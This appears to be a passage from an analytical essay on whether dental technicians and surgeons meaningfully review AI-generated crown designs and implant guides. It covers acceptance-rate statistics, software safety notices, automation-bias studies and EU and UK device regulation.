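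Two minutes may be enough for an ordinary molar crown with a clear margin, because a technician can read a colour map of the contacts in seconds. It is less likely to be enough for an irregular margin or a long bridge. In the comparison of implant crowns that Lombardi and Perez report, a technician's corrections added about four minutes to each proposal. The time condition would still hold if the technician could spend ten minutes on a hard case without penalty. Azernikov doesn't say whether Glidewell sets a daily quota, though he presents the higher count as a success.

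Laboratories that screen slides of cells under a microscope face a similar problem, and US rules limit their pace. Gagnon (2012), in *Introduction to Semi-Automated Cytology Workload*, explains that a supervisor sets each reader's maximum workload from that person's own performance and reassesses it every six months. Nobody may read more than 100 slides in an eight-hour day, and laboratories may not use that ceiling as a target. A review summarised in CAP Today found that faster screening lowers accuracy and can cancel the benefit of automated imaging, and concluded that 100 slides a day is too many for most readers. The 100-slide limit doesn't carry over to crowns, but a dental laboratory could use the same method and measure how many errors each technician catches at a given pace. Azernikov reports no such measurement.

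The standard for review is also vague. Azernikov says the technician reviews the design's "overall quality". By contrast, DTX Studio's *Inspect the surgical template*, a help page for an implant planning program, tells users to check that no sleeve touches a neighbouring tooth. Two reviewers are more likely to agree on whether a sleeve touches a tooth than on whether a crown is good overall.

Glidewell's later checks can't catch a design error missed at approval, because cameras measure the finished crown against the approved design. If the two match, the company glazes and ships the crown. A crown with a cusp that is too high therefore passes if the mill has reproduced the design accurately. Glidewell's *AI-Driven Manufacturing and Design* (2026) says that AI now generates more than 95% of the company's design proposals, or 5,000 to 6,000 units a day. At that volume, a 1% rate of missed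 defects would mean 50 to 60 defective units a day.

Competence is the more doubtful condition in dental practices that use Glidewell's chairside system. Recognising a misplaced margin takes much the same knowledge as drawing a correct one, although Azernikov writes that design in these practices has become "mere verification", so anybody can do it. Practices can ask Glidewell's designers for help, but this solves the problem only if users realise they need it.

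### A customer who pays only for approved designs

3Shape sells crown designs through an online service called Automate. A design costs $2.99 for delivery in 90 seconds or $1.99 for delivery in ten hours. The customer looks at a series of screenshots, approves the design, then pays and downloads it.

In Dental Tribune's report on the launch, Rob Laizure Jr, chief executive of the 3Shape-owned design service FullContour, says that technicians accepted more than 90% of designs without changes. He says this shows how effective the service is, because technicians pay only for the designs they accept.

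The rule removes one penalty for rejection, because the laboratory owes nothing for a design it turns down. But the laboratory still needs a crown, and at Glidewell's old pace a technician would take about ten minutes to design one. Someone who sees a faulty bite and expects to fix it in three minutes therefore has good reason to pay the $2.99, and so the payment doesn't show whether the buyer noticed the fault, since someone who missed it will pay too.

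Since 2025, 3Shape has included AI designs in its LabCare service package, free of charge up to an annual cap. For LabCare customers, approval and payment are no longer linked.

Customers' lack of information is a more serious problem than price. A screenshot can't show a gap on the far side of the crown. Customers with a recent version of 3Shape's Dental System can open and edit the crown themselves, so their closest inspection, which is the review that matters, may come after approval. A customer who sends the file straight to the mill has approved the crown's general shape but probably not its edge.

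The volume of designs affects how long review takes. In an interview with Dentistry Today, Karl Hollenbeck of 3Shape says that a laboratory can upload a thousand scans and receive a thousand designs in five minutes, and that users review every design. At one minute per design, reviewing a thousand would take almost 17 hours. 3Shape's website lists a how-to video on bulk review.

### exocad's three ratings

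When exocad's DentalCAD displays an AI crown, it also displays a form with three choices. Users who say they are happy with the result enter a fast workflow. Those who choose to use the design but customise it manually get an extra step for placing the tooth. If users reject the design as not acceptable, the program ignores it and loads a library tooth.

The user can easily reject the AI's design and still finish the crown in the normal way, so this form of approval leaves the user with real authority over the design. However, accepting the design shortens the workflow, which gives a busy technician a small incentive to approve it.

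The rating form appears before the user defines the margin line and checks the bottom of the crown, so a "happy" rating can't be an approval of the crown's edge. The company's developers also receive the ratings as feedback on crown shape, and a quick impression may be enough for that. The decision that could count as approval comes at the end, when the user merges and saves the finished crown.

### A surgeon who first sees the finished guide

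Suppose an outside planner designs and prints a surgical guide, then sends it to a surgeon who has not seen the plan. According to *Digital Implant Planning and Surgical Guides*, the surgeon must verify before operating that the guide fits and seats properly. This check can be substantive approval of the guide's fit, but it is only nominal approval of the implant's position, however experienced the surgeon is, because a guide that fits the teeth perfectly can still direct the drill towards a nerve.

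Sterz and colleagues distinguish real but unattractive options from pseudo-options, which only seem to make a difference. Once the patient is in the chair, postponing the operation is a real but unattractive option. Approving the plan at that stage is close to a pseudo-option, because the guide is already printed and the surgeon's signature can't change the position of its sleeves.

Under the University of Maryland School of Dentistry's *Clinic Manual*, a student finalises a surgical guide only after a supervising prosthodontist has approved the plan and the surgeon has then come to the clinic to approve it with a prosthodontist present. Glidewell also requires the dentist's explicit approval before it prints a guide, and sends a report that points out problems such as doubtful bone density. This gives the dentist information and authority in time to use them. Yet the manager of Glidewell's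 planning team quotes dentists as saying that they now spend "far less time examining each case".

Dentists can also lack the competence to check a plan. Kim, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *The Utilisation, Knowledge and Opinions Regarding Static Computer‐Assisted Implant Surgery*, surveyed dentists in Australia and New Zealand. A laboratory or other company had planned or influenced the implant position in 56.8% of guided cases. Dentists with more than ten years' experience were more likely to adjust such a plan, while those with up to five years were more likely to leave planning entirely to the other party. The dentists who most need help with planning may therefore be the least able to check the plans they receive. Only 1.36% of the dentists approached replied, so these figures may not represent the profession as a whole.

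### Why a 94% acceptance rate cannot settle the matter

3Shape now says that Automate's acceptance rate is more than 94% and that over 5 million designs have been downloaded. Dental Products Report's *5Ws 3Shape Automate* (2021), based on information from the company, reported a rate of 92%. Glidewell claimed 98% for its own software in *Artificial Intelligence, Authentic Results* (2023), a sponsored article that doesn't define acceptance.

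It is also unclear which designs 3Shape counts in its 94% figure. In Dental System, a user can accept a proposal for production or for editing. If the figure includes both, it counts designs that technicians later corrected. Laizure's figure of more than 90% excludes edited designs, so the two figures can't be compared directly.

Even with a clear definition, the acceptance rate would not reveal how many approved designs are defective. Let *p* be the share of proposals with a clinically relevant defect, *s* the share of those defects that reviewers catch, and *f* the share of sound designs that they reject by mistake. Reviewers then reject *ps* of all proposals correctly and (1 − *p*)*f* wrongly, so the acceptance rate is

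A = 1 − ps − (1 − p)f

The defective designs that get through make up *p*(1 − *s*) of all proposals. As a share of the approved designs, this gives

residual defect rate = p(1 − s) / A

The next table applies these formulas to three hypothetical laboratories, each with 1,000 proposals.

| | Catches every defect | Catches half | Rejects at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective proposals (p) | 60 (0.06) | 100 (0.10) | 100 (0.10) |
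| Defects caught (s) | 60 (1) | 50 (0.5) | 6 (0.06) |
| Sound designs rejected (f) | 0 (0) | 10 (0.011) | 54 (0.06) |
| Designs approved | 940 | 940 | 940 |
| Approved designs with a defect | 0 (0%) | 50 (about 5%) | 94 (10%) |

All three laboratories could advertise a 94% acceptance rate. In the last one, reviewers reject 6% of the defective designs and 6% of the sound ones, which is no better than rejecting designs at random. The designs they approve are exactly as likely to be defective as the unreviewed proposals.

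If the share of defective proposals is known, the acceptance rate sets a minimum for how many defective designs reviewers approved. For example, when 10% of proposals are defective and reviewers reject only 6% of all proposals, at least 4% of proposals must be both defective and approved, however skilled the reviewers are. That minimum is about 4.3% of the approved designs.

A rising acceptance rate is equally ambiguous. Suppose the share of defective proposals stays at 10% and reviewers never reject a sound one. If they accept 92% of proposals, they catch 80% of the defective ones, and 2.2% of approved designs are defective. If they become less careful and catch only 60%, the acceptance rate rises to 94% and the share of approved designs that are defective nearly doubles, to 4.3%. 3Shape's proposals may well have improved since 2021, but less careful review would also have raised the acceptance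 rate.

If technicians correct some accepted designs before milling them, the finished crowns could have fewer defects than these formulas give. Customers might also abandon a service whose crowns kept failing, so 5 million downloads are some evidence that the designs are useful, but that evidence comes from what customers learn after approval. Measuring the residual defect rate would require a second, more thorough check of a sample of approved designs.

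### The case for quick review

A laboratory manager could accept all of this and still defend a short review of crowns. Most proposals are good, so a long inspection would usually find nothing. Dentists return fewer crowns than before, which suggests that technicians aren't missing much. The clinician also tries the crown on before cementing it, so a missed error can still be caught before it becomes permanent.

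The argument from good proposals is stronger than it may sound, because review finds fewer defects per hour as proposals improve. At 2.4 minutes each, reviewing 1,000 crowns takes 40 hours. If 10% are defective and the technician catches 80% of those, the laboratory finds one defect every half hour. At the same catch rate, if 2% are defective, it finds one every two and a half hours. Better proposals can also reduce the remaining defects more than better review does. A laboratory that catches half of the defects when 2% of proposals are defective has a residual defect rate of about 1%, compared with 2.2% for one that catches 80% when 10% are defective.

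However, none of the companies' figures includes *p*, which can differ between teeth, as Hlaing and colleagues showed with molars and incisors. The manager can reply that quick review is meant for ordinary molars, and that front teeth, deep overbites and unclear margins can go to a slower queue. This is a good reply if the laboratory sorts its cases before the review begins, and it could start with exocad's list of difficult cases, such as extra or missing teeth. The reply is much weaker if technicians have to notice a hard case within the same two minutes.

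Glidewell claims that returns have fallen but has published no rate to support this. In *How to Reduce Crown Remake Rates and Recover Lost Chair Time*, Relyea (2026), the company's head of marketing, also claims fewer remakes. He says most laboratories would consider it normal for 10% of crowns to need a remake or significant adjustment, but gives no equivalent figure for Glidewell.

Whether a crown is rejected depends on the dentist as well as the crown. *Remake Rates for Single-Unit Crowns in Clinical Practice* (2019) followed 3,750 crowns from 205 American dentists, who rejected 3.8% of them. Individual rejection rates ranged from 0% to 42%, and 58% of the dentists rejected none. The 58% figure is weak evidence of careless checking because each dentist assessed only about 18 crowns on average. If every dentist had rejected crowns at the overall rate, about half would have rejected none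 by chance. Chance is a poor explanation for the 42% rate, although that dentist may have had a bad laboratory rather than a strict standard.

Dentists also overlooked some faults before AI, so a fall in returns could still indicate better designs or review if other conditions stayed the same. At Glidewell, however, digital impressions overtook physical ones in March 2023, and by 2025 about 70% of cases came directly from intraoral scanners. Better scans could have reduced returns even if the designs and their review had not improved.

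Try-in is the most important premise because it can catch errors regardless of how the design was made. It clearly catches some, such as the faulty bites in *Artificial intelligence in fixed implant prosthodontics*. In the remake study, the most common reasons for rejection were poor contact with the neighbouring teeth, errors at the margin and poor appearance.

Clinicians are less consistent about the margin. Bronson, Lindquist and Dawson (2005), in *Clinical acceptability of crown margins versus marginal gaps*, asked nine prosthodontists and ten dental students to judge 16 crown surfaces on extracted teeth with a thin metal probe called an explorer. The gaps ranged from 40 to 615 µm, and participants rejected surfaces with larger gaps more often. When they judged the same surfaces again six months later, the typical prosthodontist changed one verdict and the typical student changed three.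 The teeth were in a mannequin, without the saliva and blood that can make a margin harder to judge in a patient.

Two imperfect checks can still work well together. If 100 crowns in 1,000 are defective, a technician who catches half leaves 50, and a dentist who catches half of those leaves 25. This holds only if the dentist is as likely to catch the errors the technician missed as any others. Both may miss a slightly open margin under the gum, and neither an explorer nor marking paper will reveal that the material is too thin in one spot. Errors caught at try-in still take up time. In Relyea's example of a crown that won't seat, the dentist spends about ninety minutes on it and the patient has to come back another day. The laboratory saves a few minutes of review, but much of the burden of its mistakes falls on the practice and the patient.

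For an ordinary back tooth with a visible margin, quick review is defensible if the laboratory measures how many errors get through and the dentist does a proper try-in. It is harder to defend when the dentist assumes the laboratory has checked everything.

### Whether the argument carries over to guides

A clinician can't try in an implant's position before making it final, as they can with a crown. When approving the plan for a surgical guide, the clinician therefore has to catch errors that they might have found later with a crown.

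Returns are also less informative for guides than for crowns. A dentist sends a bad crown back to the laboratory, but a surgeon who distrusts a guide may put it aside and continue by hand. In Kim and colleagues' survey, 85% of dentists who had used guided surgery had at some time placed an implant somewhere other than planned, and about half did so at least sometimes. Some of these changes probably corrected a bad plan. But the laboratory may never hear of them, and they depend on a surgeon who can work without the guide. Kim and colleagues worry that inexperienced clinicians who rely too much on guides may lack that skill.

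The premise that AI proposals are good has some support, since specialists accepted most AI plans in the studies of Relu's software. Glidewell's planning manager, Rueben Romero, calls guided planning "virtually foolproof". He says that the software prevents a planner from placing an implant too close to a nerve or sinus, and that the drill can then go only where the plan directs it. But neither safeguard protects the nerve if its canal is traced incorrectly.

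Skipping a careful review also saves little time compared with the harm at stake. Experts in those studies planned a single implant from scratch in six or seven minutes, so even a review that long would add little to a surgical case. A surgeon who checks the CBCT slices before printing can still move the implant at no risk to the patient.

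## Why reviewers miss errors in a finished design

A surgeon can approve a sound implant plan and still drill to the wrong depth, because the software produces the list of drills separately. This happened to a dentist in India who used the planning software exoplan 3.1. exocad's *Field Safety Notice #423314 related to exoplan 3.1 Rijeka* (2026), revised on 13 May 2026, describes the case and a second fault that the company found itself. The notice is relevant to AI-generated guides because the person who checks such a guide works from the same kind of report, though it does not attribute either fault to AI.

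### Two separate faults in exoplan 3.1

The dentist had planned a 10 mm implant made by Straumann. The surgical report, which lists the drills in order, had errors in four steps and gave drills too short for the plan. The dentist did not notice the errors before treatment, and the hole was too shallow. A longer drill and a different handle brought it to the planned depth through the same guide, and the patient was unharmed. exocad attributes the errors to the software and says that later versions had already fixed the fault.

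The other fault was in a library, a file that matches instruments to implants in exoplan. exocad found it in internal testing and knows of no injury from it. A drill handle sits in the guide's sleeve and holds the drill at a set height. In two consecutive steps, the report showed a 1 mm handle instead of a 3 mm one, so a surgeon who followed it could drill up to 2 mm too deep. This happened only with certain implants 6 mm long and 5.5 or 6.5 mm wide, when used with a 5 mm sleeve at its lowest setting and the partially guided protocol for hard bone. Health Canada's *Exoplan*, a Type II recall notice, describes only this fault.

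| Review point | Drills too short (reported case) | Wrong handle (library fault) |
|---|---|---|
| G3. Implant plan | Nothing wrong to find | Nothing wrong to find |
| G4. Guide design and drilling instructions | Wrong drills in four steps; the reviewer needs Straumann's own drill sequence for comparison | A 3 mm handle in step 3, then a 1 mm handle in steps 4 and 5; the reviewer needs the same sequence, or a reason to question the change |
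| G5. Seating check | The guide fits | The guide fits |
| G6. Drilling and placement | The implant stops above its planned position | The hole is too deep, and the implant still goes in |

The first fault was discovered because an implant won't go all the way into a hole that is too shallow. If a hole is too deep, the implant still goes in, and the surgeon may learn of the error only from an X-ray or from a patient whose lip stays numb. A shallow hole also carries some risk. According to exocad, an implant can break if the surgeon backs it out to drill again, or spin without gripping the bone if the surgeon forces it deeper.

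Both faults were visible in the report, but a reviewer can see a number without knowing that it is wrong. exocad's sample *Surgical Guide Report* (2024) shows a 12 mm implant whose top lies 9 mm below the top of the sleeve. It lists 23 mm drills and a handle marked +1 mm. Adding 12, 9 and 1 gives 22 mm, which is 1 mm less than the drill length. A reader has to know how that system measures its drills to tell whether the extra millimetre is an allowance or a mistake. A surgeon without that knowledge can only nominally approve the drill list, however carefully they have checked the plan.

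### Similar faults, and errors the screen does not show

exocad had warned users about drilling depth twice before. exocad's *Field Safety Notice related to exoplan* (2023) describes a library that selected an 8 mm drill for a 6 mm implant made by Bicon. In exocad's *Field Safety Notice #271391 related to exoplan 3.1 Rijeka* (2023), the software placed the sleeve 7 mm above the implant but listed drills for a sleeve at 9 mm. Either fault would have made the hole 2 mm too deep. The company found both itself and knew of no injuries.

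All three faults that deepened the hole involved short implants, 6 mm long or, in one notice, 6 or 8 mm. Surgeons often choose such implants because there is little bone above the nerve or below the sinus. Drilling 2 mm too deep would use up an entire 2 mm safety margin, even without the average surgical error of 0.88 mm that Werny and colleagues found.

A reviewer who compared the sleeve height with the drill list could have caught the 9 mm mismatch. SICAT's *DRINGEND* (2020), a German safety notice about the planning program SICAT Implant 2.0, describes an error that this comparison would not reveal. The plan and the planning report were correct, but when a user exported the case for one family of guides, the software shifted the implant and sleeve along the implant's axis. The cause was a mix-up between the implant's length in the manufacturer's catalogue and its total length. Depending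 on the implant, the hole could be up to 0.8 mm too deep or 7.3 mm too shallow. RegDataLab's *Z-2951-2020 Class II Terminated* (2020), a copy of the US recall record, reports that a dentist found the error but doesn't give the circumstances. To catch it before surgery, a reviewer would have had to open the exported file or measure the sleeve on the printed guide.

Some reports give a result without the evidence for it. The sample *Implant Planning Report* from exocad (2024) records the alignment of the scans as "Acceptable". A surgeon can see from this that somebody accepted the match, but has to go back to the scan slices to check whether it was good. Sometimes the software also fails to display information it has. The release notes for coDiagnostiX 10.9 list a fix for a surgical protocol whose narrow columns cut off the text.

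Faults can also arise in manufacture or dispatch, after the last design review. AI Analytics' *FDA recall Z-2287-2023* (2023) reproduces a US record of Materialise shipping the wrong versions of two jaw surgery guides. According to Dentaltown's *FDA Posts Class 2 Recalls for Two Straumann Full-Arch Implant Restorations* (2026), Straumann recalled 11 full-arch restorations because the surface where the screw sits was wrong. The company is still investigating the cause, which may or may not have been the design.

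None of these notices shows how often reviewers miss errors. A surgeon who spots a wrong drill and picks the right one has little reason to report it, and an error that causes no trouble may never be discovered.

### Six ways to miss a high cusp

Suppose a proposed crown has a cusp 0.3 mm too high. If the program doesn't display contacts with the opposing tooth, the technician can't see the error. If it does display them, the technician may notice the overlap but approve the crown anyway because the software is usually right, or may never check because the software gave no warning. Both are examples of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output. A technician may also anchor on the proposal, lowering the cusp by only 0.2 mm because the proposed height still seems roughly right.

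A reviewer who has not seen a high cusp for months may stop looking for one, and a reviewer in a hurry may check only half of the chewing surface. A reviewer who has never learned to shape a crown may look straight at a high cusp and see nothing wrong.

There appears to be no published experiment in which researchers planted errors in crown designs or surgical guides and counted how many the reviewers caught. Most of the evidence comes from studies of people reading medical images, including dental X-rays.

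### Accepting a wrong answer

*Human-AI Collaboration in Proximal Early Caries Lesion Detection* (Gonzalez-Valenzuela, Vu and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest dental experiment. Six final-year dental students, six general dentists and six dental radiologists looked for early decay on 369 tooth surfaces in 25 X-rays. They first worked alone, then at least four weeks later read the same X-rays with a commercial program that marked suspected decay. Three experienced radiologists had agreed on the reference answers. The researchers planted no errors, but the program itself missed 45% of the decayed surfaces.

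| | Decayed surfaces found, alone | Decayed surfaces found, with AI | Sound surfaces recognised, alone | Sound surfaces recognised, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 59% | 60% | 95% | 97% |
| General dentists | 72% | 64% | 92% | 97% |
| Radiologists | 78% | 70% | 91% | 94% |
| The program by itself | | 55% | | 99% |

The X-rays contained 152 decayed surfaces and 217 sound ones. With the program, the average dentist missed about 12 more decayed surfaces and raised about 11 fewer false alarms. Overall accuracy did not change significantly for dentists or radiologists, but their errors shifted towards the program's pattern of few false alarms and many misses. They also became more confident, even when they were wrong.

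The AI session always came second, so practice or fatigue could explain part of the change, and the groups of six were small. The result is still relevant to design review because most of the program's errors were omissions. A technician may assume that a contact map with no red on it shows no problem, as these dentists seem to have assumed about unmarked teeth. An even closer case is a surgeon checking a CBCT scan on which the software has failed to label a branch of the nerve canal.

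Experiments with planted errors have found larger effects. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes one by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. In a separate test of 60 mammograms, AI missed the abnormality in 14 and raised a false alarm in 14 others. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that for the missed cases, radiologists without AI had 32% higher sensitivity than those with it.

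The effect was smaller in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography study that recorded each participant's answer before and after they saw the AI's. Accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong (9.6 among students). On those figures, the AI would improve average accuracy if it were right in more than about a quarter of cases. Answering first may have protected the participants, although the two studies differ in too many ways to be sure. A technician who opens a finished crown has usually not designed their own first, and so lacks this possible safeguard, as Dratsch's radiologists did.

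Explanations from the AI may not help reviewers much. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* covers an experiment in which clinicians using a deliberately biased model were right 61.7% of the time, and 63.9% when the model also explained its predictions. The difference was not statistically significant.

Automation may not be the only reason reviewers miss errors. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an earlier experiment by Gaube and colleagues, who gave doctors advice written by people but labelled some of it as coming from AI. Wrong advice lowered the doctors' accuracy under either label. A technician checking a colleague's crown might therefore be misled in much the same way as one checking an AI-generated crown.

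The effort needed to correct an error also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI-labelled suggestions and corrected fewer of the wrong ones when a correction took extra work. In a dental laboratory, correcting a crown takes minutes rather than the single click needed to approve it.

### Correcting an error by too little

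Automation bias and anchoring often occur together, but Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, measured them separately. They asked 28 pathology professionals to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI estimate on the screen. The following equation summarises how the final estimates depended on the other two:

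final estimate = constant + 0.55 × own earlier estimate + 0.44 × AI estimate

When the AI estimate was 10 points higher, the final estimate was on average 4.4 points higher. This can be reasonable, since averaging two opinions often gives a better answer than either alone, and participants were more accurate with AI. But the AI's estimate still influenced participants when it was poor, though less strongly.

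Nobody seems to have measured this pull in crown design. If it were equally strong there, a technician who would otherwise have removed the full 0.3 mm from the high cusp would remove about 0.17 mm and leave the crown 0.13 mm too high. Technicians can avoid this error because the design program measures the overlap. Anchoring is likely to be a bigger problem in decisions that no measurement settles, such as how to tilt a front tooth, how to angle an implant, or where to draw the margin line through a blurred part of the scan.

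### Rare errors

Errors were far more common in these experiments than a laboratory would tolerate. In Dratsch's experiment, 30% of the suggestions after the trust-building phase were wrong, and in the test that Hall describes, AI erred on 47% of the mammograms. If 1% of surgical guides had a serious fault, a surgeon who used 20 guides a year would meet a faulty one every five years on average, and would have a 37% chance of meeting none in the first hundred cases. By then the surgeon would have good reason to trust the guides and little practice in recognising a bad one.

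The experiments can't show how well reviewers perform under those conditions. Reviewers might do worse because they no longer expect to find anything. Readers who face a wrong answer in every third case may learn that the AI is unreliable, which could make them more careful than a technician who almost always sees good crowns. A realistic test would have to be large. With faults in 1% of designs, researchers would need 3,000 designs to include 30 faulty ones, which is 15 days' work for one of Glidewell's fastest technicians at 200 crowns a day.

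### Time pressure

Rosbach and colleagues also put a ten-second countdown on half of the images. Under the countdown, average error rose from 13.6 to 15.3 percentage points without AI, but only from 11.7 to 12.2 with it. Participants were therefore more accurate with both AI and the countdown than with neither. This supports laboratory managers who think good software makes quick work safer.

The countdown also made participants rely more on the AI, whose weight in the equation rose from 0.41 to 0.48. The researchers counted a case as automation bias when someone working alone had been on the correct side of a 25% clinical threshold, then moved to the wrong side along with the AI. There were 19 such cases with the countdown and 19 without it. Their average error was larger with the countdown (27.8 points versus 19.4), but with so few cases and such widely scattered errors, the difference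 could easily be due to chance.

A ten-second limit on one image is a poor model of a day's work in a dental laboratory. A technician may have two minutes for each crown but has to stay attentive through perhaps 200 of them, and the study doesn't test that kind of fatigue.

### Loss of design skill

Technicians who stop drawing crowns may gradually lose the ability to judge them. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) makes this argument about pathologists who examine cell smears. If software does the routine part, they see less of the normal range of variation and become less able to recognise its errors. This is a plausible argument rather than an experimental finding.

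A newcomer, by contrast, could fail to acquire the skill at all. *Artificial intelligence-assisted training for proximal caries diagnosis by undergraduate dental students* tested students who had learned to read X-rays with AI. When they later worked without it, their scores did not differ significantly from those of students who had trained without AI. This is mildly reassuring about a limited period of training, but it is weak evidence about a technician who spends five years approving margin lines and rarely draws one. Reading decay on an X-ray is also a different skill from shaping a chewing surface.

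Deskilling is therefore the least well supported of these explanations in dental design. It is also the hardest for a practice to notice, because a reviewer who has lost the skill of checking designs will find fewer errors, and the records will look as if the software had improved.

### Evidence that experts resist bad output

Experts reject some of what the software proposes. Rosbach and colleagues found that participants followed the AI across the clinical threshold in only 67 of 560 assessments made with AI. More experienced participants relied on it less. The dental radiologists in the caries study found 70% of the decayed surfaces while using a program that found 55%, so they must have overruled it many times.

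The survey by Kim and colleagues found that dentists also depart from implant plans, and specialists rejected some of the AI plans from Relu's software. But those specialists were asked to judge each plan and did not know whether a person or a program had made it. A busy surgeon who has paid for a plan and has a patient waiting is under more pressure to accept it.

Reviewers can also resist the software without recognising its errors. The pathologists were reluctant to change their minds whether the AI was right or wrong. Of the 67 changes they made, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 introduced one. Those 38 are about 7% of the 560 assessments, the automation bias rate that Rosbach and colleagues report. This rate understates how often people follow bad advice, because the AI was right in many of those assessments. But it may also count some changes that the AI did not cause, since a person who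 first estimated 24% could easily say 26% two weeks later without help.

Such figures depend on having correct answers to compare against. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, had 51 high-school students look for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays, with and without a deliberately imperfect AI. Measured against the labels in a public database, their accuracy rose from 60.4% without AI to 65.3% with it. An independent panel of one radiologist and two trainees found 23 of the 50 images too uncertain to classify as diseased or healthy. On the other 27, accuracy rose only from 78.4% to 80.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. Whether the students seemed to rely too much on the AI also depended on how the researchers treated the uncertain images.

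A test of crown review could have the same problem. If it counted a shallow groove as an error, a technician who left the groove alone would seem to have trusted the software too much, when they might have liked the shape. Researchers could avoid this by planting errors that break a firm limit, such as a cusp that stops the patient from closing their teeth together or a drill list that makes the hole 2 mm too deep.

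## Who prescribes, who manufactures and who is responsible

After a crown or an implant fails, "the dentist signed it off" can mean four things. The dentist may have prescribed the device, by ordering it for a patient and specifying its features. The dentist may have manufactured it, which in EU device law means making it, or having it made, and marketing it under one's own name. As a registered professional, the dentist also has duties that a regulator can enforce even if nobody was hurt. The dentist may also be liable, meaning they must compensate the patient for harm.

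A dentist who designs and mills a crown in the practice may hold all of these responsibilities. If a laboratory makes the crown, the dentist's signature on the order does not relieve the laboratory of its duties as manufacturer.

### What an EU prescription has to specify

Under Article 2(3) of the EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR), a person authorised by national law must prescribe a custom-made device in writing. The prescription must give "specific design characteristics", for which that person is responsible. The device must be for one particular patient, to meet that patient's individual needs. The full definition, which Green reproduces, excludes devices mass-produced by industrial processes, even those made to a prescription.

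The Medical Device Coordination Group's *Questions and Answers on Custom-Made Devices* (2021) gives a crown made to a dentist's prescription as an example of a custom-made device. Representatives of the member states endorsed this guidance, but it is not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the regulation means.

According to the guidance, a prescription needs at least the patient's name or a pseudonym, and design characteristics that the prescriber has specified for that patient's anatomy or condition. Dental impressions and models, including 3D model data, also count as design characteristics if they accompany a written prescription. Dimensions alone, such as CT scan files, do not count. For a bone plate, the prescriber would have to add details such as its thickness, screw positions or material.

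An intraoral scan could fall on either side of this line because it is both a 3D model and a set of measurements, so a dentist who sends only a name and a scan takes a risk. Adding the material and margin type would make the prescription much safer, but many of the New Zealand dentists in Conway Downey and colleagues' survey left out the margin type.

The guidance also describes patient-matched devices, which are not custom-made. A manufacturer fits these to a patient's anatomy, often from images, within fixed limits and using a process it can validate and repeat. The manufacturer alone is accountable for the design, even if it consulted a clinician. A crown that software generates from a scan has some of these features, so whether it counts as patient-matched or custom-made may depend on the content of the dentist's prescription.

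Surgical guides seem closer to the patient-matched category. The guidance includes in that category 3D-printed guides for cutting bone in knee replacements and for placing screws in the spine. It doesn't mention dental guides, but a planning centre that prints a template from a CBCT scan makes much the same kind of device. If dental guides belong in this category, the centre has to follow the standard route to market, and the surgeon's approval does not transfer responsibility for the design.

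### Whether approving a proposal counts as prescribing

If the dentist's order already specifies the crown's main features, the prescription probably meets Article 2(3) before the software generates anything. The software then proposes details that a technician would otherwise have chosen.

It is harder to decide whether the shape is part of the prescription when the dentist sends a sparse order and then approves a proposal on screen. One can reasonably argue that written approval makes it part of the prescription, because Article 2(3) requires the dentist to give the characteristics under their own responsibility, but not to draw them. However, the guidance refers to characteristics "made by the authorised person", and a dentist who accepts a finished shape has contributed very little to making it.

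The argument works only if the dentist approves the shape before milling, since the maker has to follow the prescription. A technician's approval doesn't count unless national law authorises technicians to prescribe. Even a valid approval may be a formality, because neither the definition nor the guidance sets a standard for how closely the dentist must check the shape.

### What the maker has to document

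The maker of a custom-made device supplies a statement under Annex XIII of the MDR instead of the usual declaration of conformity, and makes it available to the patient. The maker must also have a quality management system, a risk management process and a way to collect feedback from clinicians, and must report serious incidents to the authorities. One risk analysis can cover a group of similar devices, so a laboratory doesn't need a separate one for every molar crown.

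Although the prescriber "primarily determines the design", according to the guidance, the laboratory still has to work out which safety requirements apply and show that the crown meets them. Using a certified zirconia block helps only if the laboratory follows the block manufacturer's instructions.

In December 2025, the European Commission proposed exempting custom-made devices from the periodic safety update report, according to *Radical simplification of the MDR and IVDR*, a summary by the law firm Gleiss Lutz.

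### Whether a chairside crown is treatment or manufacture

The Council of European Dentists argues in *Medical Devices Regulation and Chairside CAD/CAM Procedures* (2024) that dentists who mill crowns for their own patients are treating them, not acting as manufacturers. The Council represents national dental associations, whose members would have less paperwork if it is right.

One of its arguments, that the dentist only modifies a mass-produced block already on the market and so creates no new device, is weak. The Medical Device Coordination Group accepts that a person who adapts a finished device to a patient, such as a wheelchair or spectacle frame, is not its manufacturer. But it treats dental ceramics as intermediate products for making other devices. Unlike a wheelchair, which is a finished device before anyone adjusts it, a zirconia block becomes a crown only after milling.

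The Council's other argument has more support in the regulation. To count as a manufacturer, someone must market a device under their own name as well as make it. The Council classes a dental practice as a health institution, and the MDR treats devices that these institutions make and use themselves as put into service. On this view, the dentist makes a crown without legally becoming its manufacturer. The Coordination Group's guidance on custom-made devices doesn't address this point.

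The Council acknowledges that the exemption has conditions. The practice must comply with Article 5(5) of the MDR, which limits the transfer of in-house devices to other institutions. A practice that mills crowns for another practice would therefore have a much weaker claim to the exemption than one that mills only for its own patients. Gleiss Lutz reports that the Commission has proposed relaxing the transfer limit.

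### Great Britain: the laboratory's statement and the dentist's duties

Great Britain applies its own Medical Devices Regulations 2002, while Northern Ireland follows the EU regulation. The regulator is the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). Under its guidance *Custom-made devices in Great Britain* (2020), a prescription can be either a letter or a moulded impression with an order and a request to "make as pattern". The prescriber is responsible for specifying the design characteristics.

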